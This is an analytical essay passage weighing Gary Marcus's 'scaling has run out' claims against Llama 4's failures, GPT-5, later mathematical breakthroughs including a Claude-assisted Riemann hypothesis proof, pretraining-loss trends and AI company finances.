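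Even the narrow claim about size went too far. GPT-4.5 benefited from its size, but not enough to justify the price. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* offered a simpler reading of Llama 4, that "sheer size will not save you" if you execute badly.

### What went wrong at Meta

The lack of a reasoning model explains why Llama 4 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the gap to DeepSeek V3. Meta had also used reinforcement learning, and in its announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, it credited an online stage on hard prompts with a "step change in performance".

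The most detailed account of design mistakes comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) blamed several choices in Behemoth, including chunked attention. Attention relates each token to earlier ones, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Meta reduced that computation by cutting the text into blocks, but a token at the start of a block then couldn't be related to tokens in the previous block, except in a few layers that covered the whole text. A long chain of reasoning crosses many such boundaries. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta lacked the long-context tests that would have exposed the problem.

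They also reported that Meta made two changes midway through training. It changed how the model assigns tokens to its specialised blocks, which left the model worse than if Meta had used the second method throughout. It also switched from public web data to the output of its own web crawler, then struggled to clean and deduplicate the new text. Much of this is the firm's belief about a private project. Its suggestion that Behemoth needed several times Llama 3's data, or even orders of magnitude more, is also hard to reconcile with Meta's figure of about double. But the account is specific, and bad data and untested design choices would produce a weak model at any size.

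There is less evidence of deadline pressure. Meta launched on a Saturday, which companies almost never do, and a change in its code suggested that it had moved the launch up from Monday. Al-Dahle said that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready. A rush might explain the hosting problems he blamed for the mixed reviews, but it would not explain why the models' scores stayed mediocre.

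Management probably matters more. Patel and colleagues describe competing research directions with nobody able to choose between them. People inside Meta had also fought over computing power for years. Fortune (2025) reports that many of the original Llama researchers had left by September 2023, frustrated by a fight with another Meta team over computing power. In a November 2025 interview covered by The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025), Tian Yuandong, a former research director at Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, said that limited computing resources had set off internal conflicts as LLMs became the priority. Tian also doubted traditional scaling laws, which gives Marcus some support from a well-placed source, but the complaint about scarce computing power is about Meta's organisation.

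A comparison Meta published a year later also points to its training methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's rebuilt pretraining process could match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. The claim is based on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models, the kind of measurement missing from the Llama 4 launch. But Meta was advertising its new model, and the whole field had become more efficient in the meantime. If efficiency normally improves about fourfold a year, as tmychow assumed, Meta's own mistakes account for perhaps a factor of two or three.

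### What became of Behemoth

Meta never released Behemoth. The company had planned to release it by June 2025, but by mid-May the date had slipped to "fall or later", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and that teams stopped testing it after the company announced a new superintelligence lab. eMarketer's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* relayed a later report that Meta had scrapped the model.

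Marcus's case is strongest here because Behemoth was a large model. But it used only about 40% more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that should cut the reducible error by less than 2%. This estimate ignores differences in design and data, which could easily have a larger effect in either direction. The scaling law therefore did not predict a large improvement from the extra compute alone.

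Meta responded by replacing the organisation and buying more compute. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new lab. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole rebuild to the Llama 4 release. LeCun gave a similar account from inside the company, telling the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). In October 2025 Meta also moved to cut about 600 AI jobs, while continuing to hire for Wang's team. Zuckerberg evidently thought the problem was how Meta had built its models. He could have been wrong, but he had seen the internal results and was spending his company's money on that judgement.

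## How has Marcus's reading held up against later models?

Marcus's reading looked strongest in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed much of its audience, but has looked much weaker since. By November 2026, AI models had gone from failing Olympiad problems to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's measurements showed pretraining improving faster than before. His forecast of modest profits has held up better.

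### GPT-5

When Sam Altman launched GPT-5, he compared it to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Within hours users were posting its basic errors, and Marcus collected the complaints in *GPT-5*. About 3,000 people petitioned to get an older model back, and OpenAI gave in. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. Marcus then reported with satisfaction in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that CNN, the New Yorker and others had come to agree with him.

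More sympathetic observers were also underwhelmed. The forecaster Wildeford, in another post called *GPT-5*, found that the testers he trusted mostly considered the model an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real gain in mathematics.

Marcus counted this as vindication because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck people as a radical advance, while GPT-5 was barely better than the month-old Grok 4. GPT-5 also still broke the rules of chess and mislabelled the parts of objects in pictures. He wrote that this is what hitting a wall means: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That is a much weaker claim than "Scaling has run out", because it would be true of most technologies in most years.

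The comparison with Grok 4 is also a bit unfair. Nearly three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but users got o1, o3 and several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they had already seen much of the progress by the time GPT-5 came out. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the release as a family of models with a router that picks one for each prompt, and argued that a small step in one product doesn't mean that AI has stalled.

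GPT-5 did not reach "GPT-5 level" by Marcus's own loose definition, and his low-confidence prediction that no such model would appear in 2025 looks about right. He admitted one error, expecting OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable. But his definition sets no threshold, so nobody can say which later model met it.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus criticized GPT-5 partly for its performance on ARC-AGI-2, a visual-puzzle test. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test in May 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

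Models improved just as much at mathematics. In spring 2025 none of the six models in Marcus's example scored above 5% on the US Olympiad. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The study Marcus had quoted, by Mahdavi and colleagues, described the models of early 2025, and its findings were out of date within months.

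Later models then helped solve problems that no person had solved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists the main ones. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released about 700 results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

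Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers, and it passed.

Marcus's doubts about benchmarks do not apply to results like this. A test can be contaminated only if its answer could have been in the training data, and nobody had a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The closest was a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that the draft takes a different route and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

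Benchmark gaming requires a gap between the score and the ability it is supposed to measure. Experimental Maverick could win votes with cheerful, heavily formatted answers because people like them. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, regardless of tone. The result could still mislead if the formal statement doesn't match the theorem people care about, which mathematicians can check by reading it, or if all the checkers have bugs that let the same mistake through. If a company tests 27 chatbots and publishes only the best score, luck inflates that score, but a valid proof found after a thousand attempts is still valid.

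A proof doesn't show how often the system fails. Companies could also have been choosing famous problems that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, answered that people had already been naming the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the warning sign to watch for. So claim 4 is wrong if it means that LLMs cannot do hard, original reasoning. But Marcus used the word "reliably", and a few spectacular successes can't show whether LLMs reason reliably.

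### Did larger pretraining still pay?

Whether Claim 2 holds depends on where the gains came from. Possible sources include larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and tools such as Lean.

Until late 2025, most of OpenAI's improvement came from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning that it trains models to use. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which is their error at predicting text, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

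This fits Burkov's advice that developers should train models to reason. It also means that GPT-5 didn't test larger pretraining, because OpenAI hadn't tried it. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, explains the choice with a rough example. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining, which gives the company a reason to stop building bigger models for a while.

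Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI expected the low-compute gains from reasoning to run out within about a year, and pretraining to grow again after that.

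The best evidence on whether it did comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a measure called log-perplexity for 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. For a text of N tokens, the measure is:

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower number. Reinforcement learning and tools can't have affected that number, because OpenAI measured the models before those stages.

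In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At those rates, it improved more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from a closed lab. Anthropic's curve, published in December by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. Marcus had attacked Kaplan's earlier scaling curves in 2022.

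The slow stretch in OpenAI's data supports Marcus a little, since someone looking only at the years up to 2025 could reasonably have suspected a plateau. But the slowdown ended ten months after the announcement that scaling was over, so it was only a pause.

It is less clear that size caused the improvement, because the data show loss against date, not compute, and models can improve for other reasons. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model uses, so the proportions may differ for leading models. OpenAI's test text is also all code, and a model trained on a mix with more code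 will predict code better.

Training runs do seem to have gotten bigger. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate posted on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and a model called Spud were plausibly the first large enough to make full use of 10²⁷ operations in pretraining, though this is informed guesswork about secret models. But Google may have improved its pretraining in late 2025 without a bigger model. According to the investor Tunguz, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3's large gains to improvements in both pretraining and later training. Tunguz also believes the model had no more parameters than its predecessor.

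The claim that "scaling has run out" was therefore wrong as a forecast about pretraining, which kept producing gains and then produced them faster. Marcus's milder statement, that size and data quantity alone don't predict performance, still holds. The companies would agree with it, since they spend heavily on better data and methods.

### The neurosymbolic defence

Marcus replies that he only ever predicted that pure scaling would fail. In *CONFIRMED*, he summarised his 2022 essay as arguing that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations or abstraction. He thinks later systems succeeded by adding the symbolic methods he had recommended all along.

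Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line file at its centre. Much of it is one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which he calls "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He also counts AlphaFold, AlphaProof and any chatbot that runs code as neurosymbolic. In the World Science Festival's interview *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he said that most recent progress across the field came from the "harness", the conventional software around a model.

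Marcus has a point about tools. An agent that can run its code and read the error messages will fix mistakes that a model without tools would miss. Reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding also often relies on programs to grade answers during training. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

But his definition is so broad that it is hard to see what it excludes, since nearly all software contains conditionals. ChatGPT could already run code in 2023, so by this standard the industry had gone neurosymbolic well before April 2025, when Marcus wrote "LLMs are not the way. We definitely need something better." Claude Code is an LLM with ordinary software around it, from one of the companies he had listed as failures, and a reader of the April post would not have taken it for the "something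 better".

The leaked file shows that Anthropic needed a harness, but not how much of the improvement came from it. Measuring that would require testing different models with the same harness, then the same model with different harnesses. The closest public evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles on which leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted. The adapted setup added about 30 points, but most of the gain remained without it.

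The Olympiad results support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry included AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and reached a silver-medal score. The company's 2025 entry wrote its proofs in ordinary language and reached gold, and OpenAI said its own model used no tools. Pretraining loss, which is measured without a harness, has also fallen. Tools made these systems more useful, but their neural networks also became much better, which Marcus's account leaves out.

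### Marcus on the Riemann proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. A brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but had little effect beyond chess.

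Alpöge's account only partly supports the first point. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he steered the work to the right starting point, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a key suggestion about the length of the chain of mathematical transformations the argument needed. Lean can check an idea like that, but someone or something has to think of it first. Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, although he linked to Alpöge's statement, which describes new ideas from Fourier analysis.

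The Deep Blue comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts letters. Marcus's doubt about how far the result generalises is more serious, and Williams shares it. Models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

Häggström (2026) recalled in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström, a mathematician who worries about AI far more than Marcus does, added that the result surprised almost everyone. Days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

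### Ten challenges and two scorecards

At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set out ten challenges for AI. Ordinary people could meet some of them, and only exceptional people could meet the others. In September 2026 Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was judging his own challenge, and he didn't go through the ten one by one. One challenge was to turn existing mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, with little or no human help. Two months later Claude and Alpöge had done this for their own enormous proof. That doesn't quite meet the terms, but it makes "approximately zero" hard to defend for that item. Other challenges, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book, support him better.

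Marcus had earlier predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the same list by the end of 2025. Taylor, an outside reviewer, judged this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. She thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task but not any four. Most of the other forecasts she checked had been too optimistic, including one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI solved one nine months after the deadline. Taylor warned that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists, so sceptics look better in her sample than they otherwise would.

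A much larger exercise also came out in his favour. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his posts and had Claude and ChatGPT score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus did best when he pointed at a specific technical fault. The count gives a complaint about one chatbot's error the same weight as the claim that scaling is over, and the scoring stopped before that year's mathematical results and most of the acceleration in pretraining. It is decent evidence that Marcus is good at spotting flaws in current products, but his record on where the technology is heading should be judged separately. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed him among those who had declared scaling dead.

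### Prices, competition, revenue and profits

Marcus reviewed his commercial forecasts in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), where he wrote that "prices are lower, competition is higher, and profits remain elusive". He is broadly right on prices, though he gives no figures. He was also right that OpenAI would lose its clear lead, since Anthropic and Google now compete with it at the top. His prediction that everyone would end up with similar models has held up less well, and Meta's trouble with Llama 4 is a reason to doubt it.

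OpenAI had revenue of about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, although the figure had barely changed in two months. Marcus had mostly forecast low profits, not low sales, but in April 2025 he also wrote that generative AI might be turning out to be a financial "dud", a view that customers evidently don't share given how much they spend on it.

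Marcus has been right about profits so far. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. Marcus acknowledges that Anthropic made money in one quarter, which he attributes partly to subsidies from Elon Musk.

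He also admitted that he had been wrong about timing, writing that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He thought the end might be near because Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. He had read a fall in Nvidia's shares the same way in April 2025. This time he linked the drop partly to a sudden change of leadership at Nvidia, so the share price is again a poor guide to whether the technology works.
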